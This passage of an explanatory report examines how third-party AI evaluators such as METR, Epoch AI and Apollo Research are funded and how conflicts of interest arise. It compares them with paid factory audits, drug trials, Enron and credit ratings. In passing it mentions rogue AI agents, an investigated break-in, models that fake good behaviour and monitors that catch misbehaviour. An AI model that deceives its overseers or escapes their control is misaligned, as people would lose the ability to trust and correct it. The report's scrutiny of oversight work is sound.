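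Skill mattered at least as much as who paid. Teams whose best-trained member had taken nine of the auditing firm's courses found, on average, about one more violation than teams whose best-trained member had taken two, compared with a difference of 0.6 violations associated with payment. An independent AI evaluator that can't afford good staff could therefore miss more than a competent one that charges the developer.

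Drug research shows how a payer can influence findings without making the work look worse. Drug companies fund many of the studies of their own products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review from Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical evidence, covered 75 papers comparing company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Company-funded studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked. If 50 of every 100 independent studies favored a drug, about 64 of every 100 company-funded studies would.

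Company-funded studies were also 34% more likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion, although the reviewers rated this evidence as low quality. They had only four papers on side effects, too few to show whether funding made a difference.

The reviewers also found that company-funded studies did no worse than others on any of the usual measures of good method and did better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who is getting the real treatment. But these studies' conclusions were less likely to agree with their results. The reviewers concluded that industry funding introduces a bias that the standard checks do not detect.

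The review can't show where this bias enters. A company can choose a weak rival drug for comparison, or a dose or patient group that suits its product. There may also be an innocent explanation, if companies pay mainly for studies of drugs they have good reason to think will work. Nobody assigned funders to studies at random, so the 27% probably reflects both effects.

The drug studies are a warning against relying on checklists to judge AI evaluations. If a developer narrows the scope of an evaluation, the remaining tests may still be excellent, so a reader who checks only their quality will miss the bias. The drug studies also showed a mismatch between results and conclusions, so it helps to read an evaluator's results before its summary and check whether the summary follows from them.

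### Enron and the limits on consulting

The best-known failure of an inspector paid by its client is the collapse of Enron, an American energy company, in the early 2000s. According to Koivula and Tlaie, Enron's auditor and consultant, Arthur Andersen, ignored signs of fraud because it did not want to upset a valuable client. The collapse wiped out thousands of jobs and pensions.

Enron is weaker evidence about fees than the studies above. Other accounting firms sold consulting to companies they audited without a disaster on this scale, and nobody can know whether a firm that sold Enron nothing else would have audited it better. The case does count against relying on reputation alone. Andersen was one of the largest accounting firms in the world and had many other clients to lose, and DeAngelo's theory predicts that such a firm will audit carefully. The scandal destroyed the firm. Perhaps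 the partners who handled Enron, unlike the firm as a whole, stood to lose more from losing that one client than from a scandal they thought unlikely.

American lawmakers responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which put the auditors of public companies under a new nonprofit body that decides who may audit, investigates failures and sets fines. The act also restricted the other services that auditors could sell to their clients. In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets, limited these services further and required their disclosure. Congress did not require companies to change auditors regularly, although three former heads of the commission had testified in favor of doing so. Britain does require this of its listed companies.

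Rating agencies later faced similar restrictions. In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement that required issuers to pay for ratings upfront, and the Dodd-Frank financial reform act then limited the other services the agencies could sell.

None of these changes altered who chose or paid the auditor or the agency. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. Their experiment went much further than the law did after Enron. The law may have been more limited partly because the big accounting firms and their clients would have resisted random assignment of auditors far more than a ban on some consulting work.

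AI evaluation lacks even the milder rules used in other industries. A limit on the other services evaluators can sell to the companies they evaluate would affect Accenture's commercial deal with Anthropic and might affect Goodfire's debugging work for OpenAI.

### How far the evidence applies to AI

Gujarat's reform depended on measurement. The auditors and the engineering colleges measured the same pollutants at the same outlets, using the same technology and standard procedures, so it was reasonable to suspect the auditor when their numbers differed widely. Because the legal limit was a number, the researchers could also see how many reports clustered just below it.

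A similar check on an AI evaluator would be much harder to carry out. The second team would need the same version of the model, the same tools around it and a similar amount of computing, all before the developer changed the model again. Even then, two honest teams could disagree, because getting a model to show what it can do takes skill, and the more skilled team will usually find more danger. A bonus for matching the second team's result could therefore penalize the more capable evaluator. Judgments about a developer's internal safeguards would be even harder to check, because there may be no number to compare.

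Borrowers eventually repay or default, so researchers can compare thousands of past bond ratings with what happened and identify which agencies were too generous. AI evaluators have no such record, because the worst outcomes they warn about are rare or have never happened. Repeating an evaluation to check its result looks feasible for narrow tests with fixed scoring, and these would be the sensible place to try it.

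Fewer evaluators may also be available for a given AI test. In the first year of the Gujarat study, 42 audit firms were working for the plants, and more of them wanted to join the reformed system than it could use. AI has a few dozen evaluators, and they specialize, so a lottery to choose who tests a model's knowledge of dangerous biology might have only two or three entrants. An AI evaluator also needs weeks to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues expected this problem in complicated settings such as financial auditing, and suggested assignments longer than a year.

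They also thought that reputation might keep inspectors more honest in a market with only a few of them, but that recent American history showed this was not enough without a regulator. Bond ratings are an example, since three agencies do at least 95% of the corporate bond business, according to Penn State.

An AI evaluator is in a weaker position than the credit rating agencies because it has so few possible clients. Thousands of companies issue bonds, so S&P could risk losing one of them. The rating evidence therefore probably understates the pressure on an AI evaluator that charges developers.

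A more hopeful difference is that AI evaluators often publish their reports, whereas Gujarat's audits went to a regulator that hardly read them. Outsiders can check a public report for errors and undisclosed ties, as Bak-Coleman did with METR's.

Publication is only a partial protection, though. Bond ratings were public too, and their readers had money at stake, but S&P's ratings still rose once issuers were paying. Investors seem to have only partly corrected for this. The higher ratings lowered issuers' interest costs, but Mählmann found that investors wanted a discount on bonds from companies that had long relationships with their rating agency. Readers of an AI report have less information to judge by, because they often can't see the evidence behind it and have no market price that reflects what other informed readers think. Publication also gives the developer more to lose from an unfavorable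 finding, so the developer may push harder to narrow the scope or the wording.

Bias may also be harder to notice in AI reports because developers don't always want the same result. Every plant in Gujarat wanted low readings, and every bond issuer wanted a high rating. A researcher looking for a payer's influence on AI evaluations would first have to work out which result the developer wanted in each case, and might guess wrong.

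Gujarat's audits also had a legal force that AI evaluations lack. Plants had to file an audit or risk closure, although about 30% of the plants in the study filed none in a given year. Because audits were mandatory, the regulator could assign a plant an auditor instead of letting it choose one. A leading AI developer that disliked the evaluator it drew in a lottery could decline the evaluation. If an honest evaluator did get access and reported something alarming, no regulator would be ready to impose the kind of penalty that made Gujarat's worst polluters clean up.

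## How does METR fund itself without charging developers?

METR relies almost entirely on donations and restricts who may give them. It does not accept compensation for its risk assessments, which on its *Featured Research* page include tests of new models, reviews of developers' risk reports and the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. It cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies (those building the most advanced models) or at their direction. METR also states that it has not accepted funding from AI companies for any purpose. This is not a commitment about future funding, but accepting money from those companies would seem inconsistent with refusing their employees' donations.

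The big exception is the developers' free tokens, which METR uses for its general research and engineering as well as its evaluations.

### How the rules tightened

The ban on employees' donations is recent. In 2025, Barnes described a looser rule in the Effective Altruism Forum post where she said that fundraising limited METR's recruiting. At that time METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. (The post's year is inferred from a reader's reply, which congratulates METR on a grant from "last year" that METR had announced in October 2024.)

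| Kind of support | METR's position in 2025 | METR's position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' payments for evaluations | None accepted so far | Not accepted |
| Donations from developers' employees | Accepted, except from senior decision-makers, up to half of all funding | Not accepted, including gifts they direct |
| Free model use | Accepted | Accepted |

The old limit would have let METR take nearly half its budget from people whose savings rose and fell with the value of the companies it assessed. The harm may have been small, since employees who gave money to METR probably wanted it to scrutinize their employers. But outsiders had no way to know the donors' motives, and under the ban they no longer need to.

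The phrase "at the direction of" matters because it covers gifts that an employee recommends but doesn't make directly. Many wealthy Americans give through donor-advised funds, charitable accounts whose holders recommend where the money should go. Without the phrase, an OpenAI employee could have such a fund send money to METR without violating the wording of METR's rule.

Former employees seem to be free to donate, even if they still own shares in the company they left. Small gifts may also be hard to screen, because METR recommends donating through the website every.org, which passes the money on in batches. The ban may therefore depend partly on donors' honesty, but a few small gifts from banned donors would hardly influence METR's findings.

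The ban on donations from employees of leading AI companies could cost METR a lot of money, because many of them are both rich and worried about AI.

### Where the money comes from

METR began as ARC Evals, a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and became a separate organization in December 2023. It received its first large institutional grant in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the initiative raised about $38 million for Canary, a joint effort with the research institute RAND to develop tests for dangerous capabilities and use them to monitor AI systems. About $17 million of this was for METR.

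CNBC reported that METR received $13.6 million in total contributions in 2024, which is less than the Audacious grant alone. At least $3 million of the grant must therefore have counted toward other years, so adding the two figures would count some of the money twice.

By late 2025, METR was seeking more funding. In its *Progress Report* (2025) for September to November, METR told donors it could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026 for each of its three main lines of work: measuring what models can do, assessing the risk that developers lose control of them, and studying how well automated monitors catch misbehavior. These total about $15 million, and METR also wanted money for some smaller projects.

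METR then raised almost five times as much, with $71 million in commitments, according to its *Updates* page's summary of a funding update dated August 14, 2026. The money will fund METR's three existing lines of work, as well as investigating AI incidents and tracking recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. Commitments are often paid over several years, so METR's annual budget may still be far below $71 million.

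METR names many of its donors, including large American foundations with broad interests, such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation, and smaller ones such as the Sijbrandij Foundation. Individuals from the trading firm Jane Street have also donated, as has Dylan Field, a founder of the design software company Figma. METR also receives money from pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy and the German group Effektiv Spenden, and through recommendations from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Some donors may have holdings in AI companies, which METR's ban on employees' gifts would not cover.

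METR's *Why donate?* bases its claim to independence on this "wide range of independent donors," but the list has no amounts, so readers can't tell how evenly the donors share the cost. METR could offend any one of ten equal donors and carry on, but if one donor gave half the budget, METR would have to consider that donor's wishes much as a paid evaluator considers its biggest client's. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a policy of sorting information about its funding into six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted even among its own staff. The policy doesn't state how much of the funding information is at each level.

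Two government bodies also contribute. The UK AI Security Institute appears among METR's supporters and is a research partner. The European AI Office, which oversees the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models, pays METR for technical help with methods for assessing the risk of losing control of AI. This contract is the only paid work METR mentions in its account of its funding. It could give METR some reason to find risks that justify regulation, the opposite of the incentive a developer's fee would create, but the contract's small size limits this concern.

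### What METR gains and gives up

METR gives two reasons for relying on independent funding. The first is trust. According to Barnes's 2025 post, part of METR's job is to judge developers' arguments that their own models are safe, and readers may doubt its judgment if the developer paid for it.

METR also wants to choose its own research. One of its best-known studies, a randomized trial with 16 experienced open-source programmers, found that they overestimated how much AI tools helped them. A company selling such tools would have had little reason to commission it. METR later began a larger version, which had about 40 programmers by late 2025. Its work on how long a task AI systems can complete also began without a client and became a standard reference for people forecasting AI progress.

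Because METR doesn't charge developers, it has to ask donors for money. It writes progress reports for them, and its senior staff make public appeals. Winning a large grant can make later appeals harder. One reader who replied to Barnes's post thought METR did great work but was probably not the right choice for individual donors, because the Audacious grant suggested that it could raise money from large institutions.

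Pay has been the more serious problem. Developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained their models, so METR needs researchers who could otherwise work for them. METR pays high base salaries and matches retirement contributions up to 8% of salary, but as a nonprofit it cannot offer shares.

METR is still short of researchers despite the new money. Business Standard reported that it had about 35 employees, so the $71 million comes to roughly $2 million per employee. Late in the year, METR's website listed at least 25 technical and seven operations staff, plus leaders and policy staff, which suggests a total still below about 50.

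This weakens the common argument that evaluators need developers' fees to grow. An extra $10 million from OpenAI would probably not have let METR hire many more researchers in 2026. The argument is stronger for evaluators unknown to donors, because METR's fame makes it unusually good at raising money. A new evaluator that adopted METR's policy in 2027 might face the same restrictions without being able to raise $71 million.

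Free evaluations may also make it harder for other evaluators to charge, since a developer that can name a respected evaluator on its system card for free has less reason to pay a newcomer. In an online comment, Barnes wrote that METR did not want to discourage people from starting competing organizations or to "camp the space". Several new evaluators have been founded since then, which suggests that METR has not done this, and most developers now work with more than one evaluator.

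### Why METR said it had not audited anyone

METR took its present name in December 2023 and later published a clarification that it had never audited an AI company. Its earliest work, on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, had led people to think it had. METR described that work as research collaboration, or as an informal trial of what an audit might involve.

METR had signed nondisclosure agreements, so it had no right to share its findings outside the companies. Nobody formally expected its results to affect the decision to release a model. Its access was also inadequate. OpenAI let the team test several early versions of GPT-4 but not fine-tune them (train them further on selected examples). The team never had the final version, which could handle longer inputs and sometimes solved problems better.

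These shortcomings were unrelated to payment. An auditor needs the right to see the evidence and to report on it, and working for free does not give an evaluator either right. METR also had its own reason to avoid the title of auditor, since its priority was to develop evaluation methods that anyone could use, including governments and the companies' own teams, and it did not need to be an auditor to do that.

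Barnes later explained that METR was worried about "safety-washing", or making developers look safer than they are. Some people believed that METR officially oversaw all the leading companies and would warn the public if it saw something alarming. If they relied on that belief, METR's reputation would have protected the companies without constraining them.

Because METR works for free, it also owes developers no service, whereas a company that pays an auditor can insist on a delivery date. Barnes acknowledged that METR could not commit to thorough evaluations at short notice for every leading developer, and that the companies understandably found this annoying. But she thought the companies' reluctance to share access and information was a bigger obstacle than METR's capacity. She said METR could help with little labor by reviewing a draft safety policy, checking a company's tests against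 a list of good practices, or placing an employee inside a company to observe.

Anthropic has since gone further than that last suggestion. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, the six METR researchers at Anthropic have internal tools roughly comparable to those of its risk assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval, with some limits on what it can reveal.

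That has made METR's size the tighter limit, at least at Anthropic. If METR placed six people in each of the four companies covered by its *Frontier Risk Report*, it would need 24 people, about two-thirds of a staff of 35. That would leave few people for the research on methods that METR once called its top priority.

### Conflicts that money does not create

METR's conflict of interest policy is stricter about money than about personal ties. It bans even a $50 donation from an employee, but may require only a sentence of disclosure for a friendship with the same employee. On its website, METR commits to reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing in its reports any that remain. The test quoted earlier, whether full disclosure would materially reduce a reasonable outsider's trust in the assessment, requires considerable judgment.

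The difference has a practical reason. Other donors can replace a forbidden gift, but excluding everyone with personal ties to the companies would leave METR with a much smaller and probably less competent staff. The factory audits described earlier suggest that this could do more harm than the conflicts of interest, since auditors' training mattered at least as much as who paid them.

METR has disclosed its staff's social ties and that it works from Constellation, a shared research center that also hosts some employees of AI companies. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, credited METR for its candor but thought the disclosure understated the problem. Gyges pointed out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to withdraw, and thought METR would probably fail the accountants' standard as a whole.

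The comparison is fair for personal ties, but it is less useful as a guide to what METR should do, because accounting has many auditors who have never met the client. METR could still adopt part of the rule by keeping people off assessments of companies where they have a partner or close friend, even if they work on other companies. This would become easier as its staff grows.

Barnes's case shows that removing a conflict of interest can take time even when the person wants to. She left OpenAI with shares that the company would not let her donate, put into a donor-advised fund or give to another employee. In September 2021 she instead made a legally binding pledge to give away 80% of them. She could sell only at the occasional opportunities OpenAI offered, and eventually sold them all to avoid any real or apparent conflict with METR's work.

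Evaluators also have ties to one another. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser to Transluce, as Bak-Coleman noted. Both organizations are now assessing OpenAI. Such ties make it a little less likely that one evaluator will point out another's mistakes.

METR can have a stake in its earlier advice. It helped develop the idea that companies should add safeguards as their models pass measured levels of capability, and many developers have adopted policies based on it. METR has advised developers on writing these policies, and its staff contributed to AEF-1, the standard whose disclosure questions METR now answers. If such a policy turned out to be badly designed, METR would have to criticize its own ideas to say so. This is a milder version of the problem with Goodfire's debugging work for OpenAI, because METR earns nothing from the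 advice.

### What developers can still withhold

METR's list of its risk assessments gives a rough measure of how much it depends on access. Of the 22 projects on its homepage from March 2023 to September 2026, 19 were partnerships with a developer. The other three covered models that anyone can download and run, made by the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. METR has published much other research without a developer's help, including the trial with programmers, but it has rarely assessed the risk of a leading American model without its developer's cooperation.

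This makes good relations with AI companies valuable to METR however much money it has. Barnes has said that researchers hold back criticism of these companies because of confidentiality agreements, the companies' informal power and a wish to be neutral experts instead of campaigners. A displeased company might become less keen to collaborate on research, enforce confidentiality more strictly or make life harder for a critic's friends who work there. Barnes said she was among those who had felt unable to share honest criticism beyond a small trusted group.

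METR also needs a reputation for discretion, because its work depends on companies trusting it with confidential information, and donors can't supply that trust. When Barnes left OpenAI, she signed an agreement not to disparage the company. She didn't think fear of a financial penalty had ever affected her decisions, but she wrote that the agreement probably had some effect, because she wanted to be known for keeping her word so that companies would trust her. OpenAI later told her informally that it would release her from that clause. Although METR needs companies' trust, it criticized Anthropic's February risk report.

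Gyges's stronger objection was that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. He wrote this a month before METR's researchers moved into Anthropic under an arrangement that gives them much more freedom to publish. The objection still holds, because no law obliges Anthropic to let them stay. It applies equally to evaluators that charge developers, which would also lose their fees if a developer ended the arrangement.

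Free tokens are the one remaining dependence that METR could reduce by itself. Several companies have given it ongoing free use of their models for research, even when it isn't evaluating anything for them. With $71 million in commitments, METR could pay the regular price for models already on sale and accept free use only of models that aren't. But this would leave less money for other research, and METR's funding statement doesn't include the value of the free tokens, so donors can't judge whether the extra independence would be worth the cost.

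## Is philanthropic money independent of the AI companies?

METR can turn away gifts because it has many donors. Most evaluators have fewer. Several of the largest donors in the field own shares in Anthropic, which led to a public dispute in September 2026 over whether METR was independent.

### Who gives the money

The biggest donor is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It advises wealthy people on their giving and makes grants with their money. It has given away about $7 billion, most of it from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. The couple's foundation is Good Ventures.

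According to *AI safety funder bulletin*, a list of grantmakers on the Effective Altruism Forum, Coefficient gave $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and expected to give $1 billion in 2026. Longview Philanthropy gave $60 million and expected to give $350 million. Evaluators get only part of this money, since AI safety also covers research, training and policy work.

| Funder | Main source of its money | Evaluators it has supported | Tie to an AI developer |
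|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Moskovitz and Tuna | Epoch AI, Redwood Research | The couple's foundation holds Anthropic shares |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, among others | METR, Epoch AI | Tallinn invested in Anthropic |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, and his wife, Wendy | METR, Epoch AI | Eric Schmidt invested in Anthropic |
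| Audacious Project | Many donors, brought together by TED | METR | Depends on the donor |
| Longview Philanthropy's pooled funds | Many donors | METR | Depends on the donor |

In November 2025 Coefficient gave Redwood Research $36,566,000 for work on controlling untrustworthy models and on models that fake good behavior, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, later joined METR's investigators at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, told Smith that organizations like Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support" and that government AI institutes have struggled to keep staff.

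### One donor's share of Epoch AI

METR names its donors but not the amounts they gave. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists both, so readers can calculate how much the institute relies on a single source. The percentages below are shares of the donations listed with an amount, which total about $50.1 million since 2022.

| Date | Coefficient Giving's grant | Purpose | Share of listed donations |
|---|---|---|---|
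| June 2022 | $1,960,000 | General support | 3.9% |
| February 2023 | $188,558 | General support | 0.4% |
| April 2023 | $6,922,565 | General support | 13.8% |
| April 2024 | $4,132,488 | General support | 8.3% |
| March 2025 | $70,000 | Improving its mathematics benchmark | 0.1% |
| April 2025 | $8,500,000 | General support | 17.0% |
| March 2026 | $2,740,000 | Tracking data centers | 5.5% |
| July 2026 | $600,000 | Computing | 1.2% |
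| October 2026 | $22,732,096 | General support | 45.4% |
| **Total** | **$47,845,707** | | **95.6%** |

All the other donors gave $2.2 million. Coefficient's true share is a little lower than these figures imply, because Epoch leaves out gifts under $70,000 and gives no amount for a Schmidt Sciences grant. But the missing gifts would have to total more than $3 million to bring Coefficient's share below 90%. Epoch doesn't publish the value of its contracts with companies, which include Google, OpenAI and xAI.

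By the definition of independence used earlier, displeasing Coefficient would be riskier for Epoch than displeasing any of those companies. But the form of the grants helps, because only about 7% of Coefficient's money was for a particular project and Epoch could decide how to spend the rest. By contrast, a developer that pays for an evaluation usually chooses its subject too.

Coefficient Giving has described its share of AI safety funding as "concentrated" and asked other donors to correct its blind spots. Many of its top grantees don't want any single source to provide most of their money. If a grantee sets that limit, each dollar from another donor lets Coefficient give about one more. Epoch is far from that balance. It would have needed $22.7 million from other donors to match the October grant alone, and the only other gift listed for that month was $451,000 from the Survival and Flourishing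 Fund.

Epoch also has its own financial interest in AI. It invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, as part of a diversified portfolio, so that it will have more money if AI advances quickly and its work matters more. This is sensible insurance for a research institute, but it creates a possible conflict of interest when Epoch evaluates Google's and xAI's models under contract. Under Anthropic's standard, Epoch could not hold shares in any company it was evaluating.

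### Where the September criticism came from

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators at every leading developer. Two days later, the writer Kevin Bass posted on X what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances. Bass (2026) claimed that Moskovitz had put more than $7 billion of Anthropic stock into Good Ventures, where it made up most of the portfolio, and that Good Ventures was the main funder of a network that included METR. He argued that METR therefore could not let Anthropic fail and was "on Anthropic's payroll".

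The post drew nearly 5 million views, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, which did not check the post's claims. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, also criticized METR's ties to people and investors connected with Anthropic, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*.

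Forbes reported that Moskovitz and Tuna moved Anthropic shares into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (Coacci, 2025) put the shares' value at $500 million. Moskovitz has since confirmed that all of the couple's Anthropic shares are in their foundation, with "no personal benefit".

The size of the donated holding is much less certain. Forbes later estimated it at no more than 0.8% of Anthropic. At the May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, 0.8% is worth $7.7 billion. Bass gave the same figure, so he seems to have treated an upper limit as the actual size. Good Ventures' latest available tax filing doesn't show the size of the stake. According to Protos, it reports $10.1 billion in assets and groups private investments under general headings that don't mention Anthropic. If that total valued the stake at $500 million, raising it to $7.7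 billion would make it about 45% of the portfolio, which is a lot for one stock but less than the majority Bass claimed.

The link to METR is the weakest part of the argument. METR's list of supporters includes neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving. The list isn't complete, since it ends with "many others", and a pooled fund could pass on money from either. Even so, Bass did not show that METR depends on Moskovitz's money, as his argument requires.

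### Donors with a clearer connection

Bass would have had a better case if he had started from METR's own list of supporters, which includes the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*, Tallinn and Eric Schmidt are both investors in Anthropic. Tallinn and Moskovitz were among Anthropic's first investors. METR also thanks individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm that had invested in Anthropic by December 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s*. A Jane Street employee who donates to METR does not necessarily own any of the firm's stake.

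Nobody has published the size of Tallinn's or Schmidt's holding, or how much of METR's $71 million came from either of them. Tallinn has said it is fair to question why someone worried about AI invests in it, but he rejects the idea that AI would not happen without his money.

Anthropic isn't the only developer with such ties. Moskovitz's fortune began with Facebook, now Meta, whose safety practices METR has also assessed. Any Meta shares he and Tuna still own would give them a similar interest in METR's findings about the company. Their 2017 giving included $30 million for OpenAI's nonprofit arm, as Coacci noted.

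### How a donor's stake differs from a fee

By a rough calculation, a donor's shares would put little pressure on an evaluator. Suppose the invented evaluator from earlier, with its $18 million in expected future income, gets its money from a foundation with the assets estimated above, about $17.3 billion, of which $7.7 billion is Anthropic stock. If the evaluator publishes a report so damaging that Anthropic loses a tenth of its value, the foundation loses $770 million, or about 4.5% of its assets. If the foundation then cuts every grant in proportion, the evaluator's expected income falls by about $0.8 million.

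In the earlier example, the evaluator lost $4 million, five times as much, because a harsh report offended a client, and that loss didn't depend on the client's share price falling. A real report would be very unlikely to cut Anthropic's value by a tenth, so the actual gap is much wider. Bass's own figures therefore contradict his claim that METR cannot afford to hurt Anthropic, even if Moskovitz were METR's main donor.

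But the donor might also take offense. If it became as reluctant to renew as the offended client, the evaluator would lose just as much. The pressure depends on the donor's share of the evaluator's budget and on how the donor reacts to criticism of a company it partly owns. METR's long list of donors gives it some protection from this pressure, and Epoch has much less protection.

Unlike developers, donors also can't withhold an unreleased model or redact internal records, and they don't normally see a report before the public does. A foundation that wanted a more favorable report would have to ask for one or hint that it wanted one, and an evaluator could expose that.

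Bass also argued that alarm about AI helps Anthropic by making its models seem powerful and by encouraging regulation that would favor it. A reassuring METR report would obviously help Anthropic too, so by his reasoning no finding could count against the theory. But METR's criticism of Anthropic's February risk report does count against it, because METR attacked the company's reasoning, and it is hard to see how that would help Anthropic sell anything.

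### The same people

The complaint about social ties is stronger than the one about shares. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, and in 2024 he was working there while advising METR without pay. METR's *Holden Karnofsky* page disclosed that he was married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic. He had sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, according to Fortune (2025). He has since joined Anthropic, where he led the latest rewrite of its safeguards policy.

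Karnofsky is an extreme case, but others have made similar moves. Ajeya Cotra, who used to work on AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, is now on METR's technical staff. So is Greenblatt, formerly of Redwood. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* is a departing grantmaker's explanation of why Anthropic might be the best place to do good. In early 2026 nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for a conference of the effective altruism movement, which encourages people to give where the evidence suggests their money will do the most good. That was more than twice as many as from four other leading AI companies combined, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*

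Grantmakers have rules about such ties. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires staff who recommend grants to disclose partners, close friends, former employers and financial interests, and lets the legal team make them withdraw from a decision. It also bars staff from trading shares on a restricted list. The public summary does not cover the holdings of the donors who fund the grants.

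Disclosure does little to offset an outlook that funders and AI companies share. Coefficient's founders and many of its early staff were sympathetic to effective altruism, and so were several of Anthropic's. People with similar ideas about which dangers matter will tend to fund, design and welcome the same kinds of tests, even if nobody pressures the evaluators. An evaluator that tests whether models might escape human control can find money fairly easily, while one that studies ordinary consumer harms has to look elsewhere.

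Some people in the field have complained about how much one donor's preferences matter. In a reply to *lukeprog's quick takes*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader accepted that Good Ventures might decline to fund right-of-center policy work, but wanted Good Ventures to say so openly because so many people depend on it. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt AI development, accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Nobody has shown that this was the motive, and a funder can decline to pay for a campaign for many other reasons.

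*Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* compares Coefficient's position in some fields to a monopsony, a market with only one buyer. If that buyer dislikes a scientist's idea, the scientist has nowhere else to take it. The essay acknowledges that AI safety has other funders, such as Longview and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. According to the 2025 figures, however, Coefficient gave more than six times as much as Longview.

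Even the coverage of this dispute has the same funder behind some of it. Transformer discloses that Coefficient is its main source of money.

### What Anthropic's listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. The company sold them at $83, and they closed the first day at $97.17, according to *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026). The listing did not reveal which charitable donors own shares or how large their stakes are. Only Amazon and Alphabet appeared as significant holders, and most investors with less than 5% remain unnamed.

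Donors will find it much easier to sell their Anthropic shares, though most existing holders had to agree not to sell for up to 180 days, or up to 365 if they own more than 0.5% of the company, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Moskovitz's foundation could own more or less than 0.5%. After November 2027 at the latest, any donor who still holds shares will have chosen to keep them. Donors who want to support evaluators could sell their shares or publish how many they hold.

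A rule against taking money from donors who own any Anthropic shares will soon be impractical. By one estimate, index funds may buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year, so foundations with ordinary investments will end up owning a little of Anthropic without choosing to. A sensible rule would limit how much Anthropic stock a donor can own, for example to a percentage of its total assets.

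The larger change is the wealth of Anthropic's founders and employees. At the offering price, the seven founders together held stakes worth nearly $150 billion. They have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which would be almost $120 billion, or about 17 times what Coefficient has given in total. The pledges aren't legally binding. Karnofsky has written that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the kinds of nonprofits that might review its work, even though the company's policy requires reviewers to have no financial interest in it.

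METR turns down gifts from AI developers' employees, but the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI, three other AI safety nonprofits, had published no policy on them when Transformer asked in early 2026. Pooled funds may offer a way around METR's ban. An employee who gives to one of Longview's funds lets Longview choose the recipients, so if part of the gift reaches METR, it arguably did not get there "at the direction of" the employee. Longview could prevent this by keeping these employees' donations separate from the money it gives to evaluators.

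The OpenAI Foundation owns roughly a quarter of OpenAI and expected to give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, after giving nothing in 2025. An evaluator that took the foundation's money while assessing OpenAI would have a far closer financial tie to the company than anyone has shown between METR and Anthropic.

### How secure the money is

TNW pointed out that if philanthropy comes to depend on AI shares, a crash would cut the budget for checking AI companies just when people had most reason to check them. This is mostly a future risk, because the money Coefficient has given so far came overwhelmingly from Facebook. The risk will grow if gifts from AI fortunes replace that money.

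The field suddenly lost a major donor in 2022, when the FTX Future Fund collapsed along with Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, the source of its money. Nonprofits lost grants they had counted on, and some had to return money. FTX had also bought $500 million of Anthropic stock, which was later sold to repay customers. Jeff Kaufman of SecureBio told Transformer that gifts from Anthropic employees would be safer than FTX's grants, because nobody could claim them back if the company's value fell. Such a fall could still cause future gifts to stop.

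Evaluators also have to win grants repeatedly. Epoch received general support from Coefficient every year from 2022 to 2026, so its leaders have always had another decision by the same funder coming soon. A five-year grant would reduce the pressure and the time spent on applications, but Coefficient would find it harder to withdraw if the work turned out badly.

Applicants compete for the attention of very few grantmakers. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for Coefficient's AI teams, describes tens of billions of dollars waiting on a "tiny number" of advisers. The funder bulletin lists 13 people at Longview working on AI safety, or about $27 million per person if Longview gives what it expected to in 2026. Coefficient has a staff of 70, or about $14 million per person. A new evaluator that fails to convince two or three of these grantmakers may have to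 consider charging developers.

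## Why does Apollo Research charge the companies it evaluates?

Apollo Research charges because it believes evaluators should earn their income from the work itself, and because its leaders doubted that a nonprofit could keep up with demand. Under a policy it set out in November 2025, it generally asks the organizations it works for to pay "fair market value", at least until the field has matured enough for unspecified "other mechanisms" to look promising.

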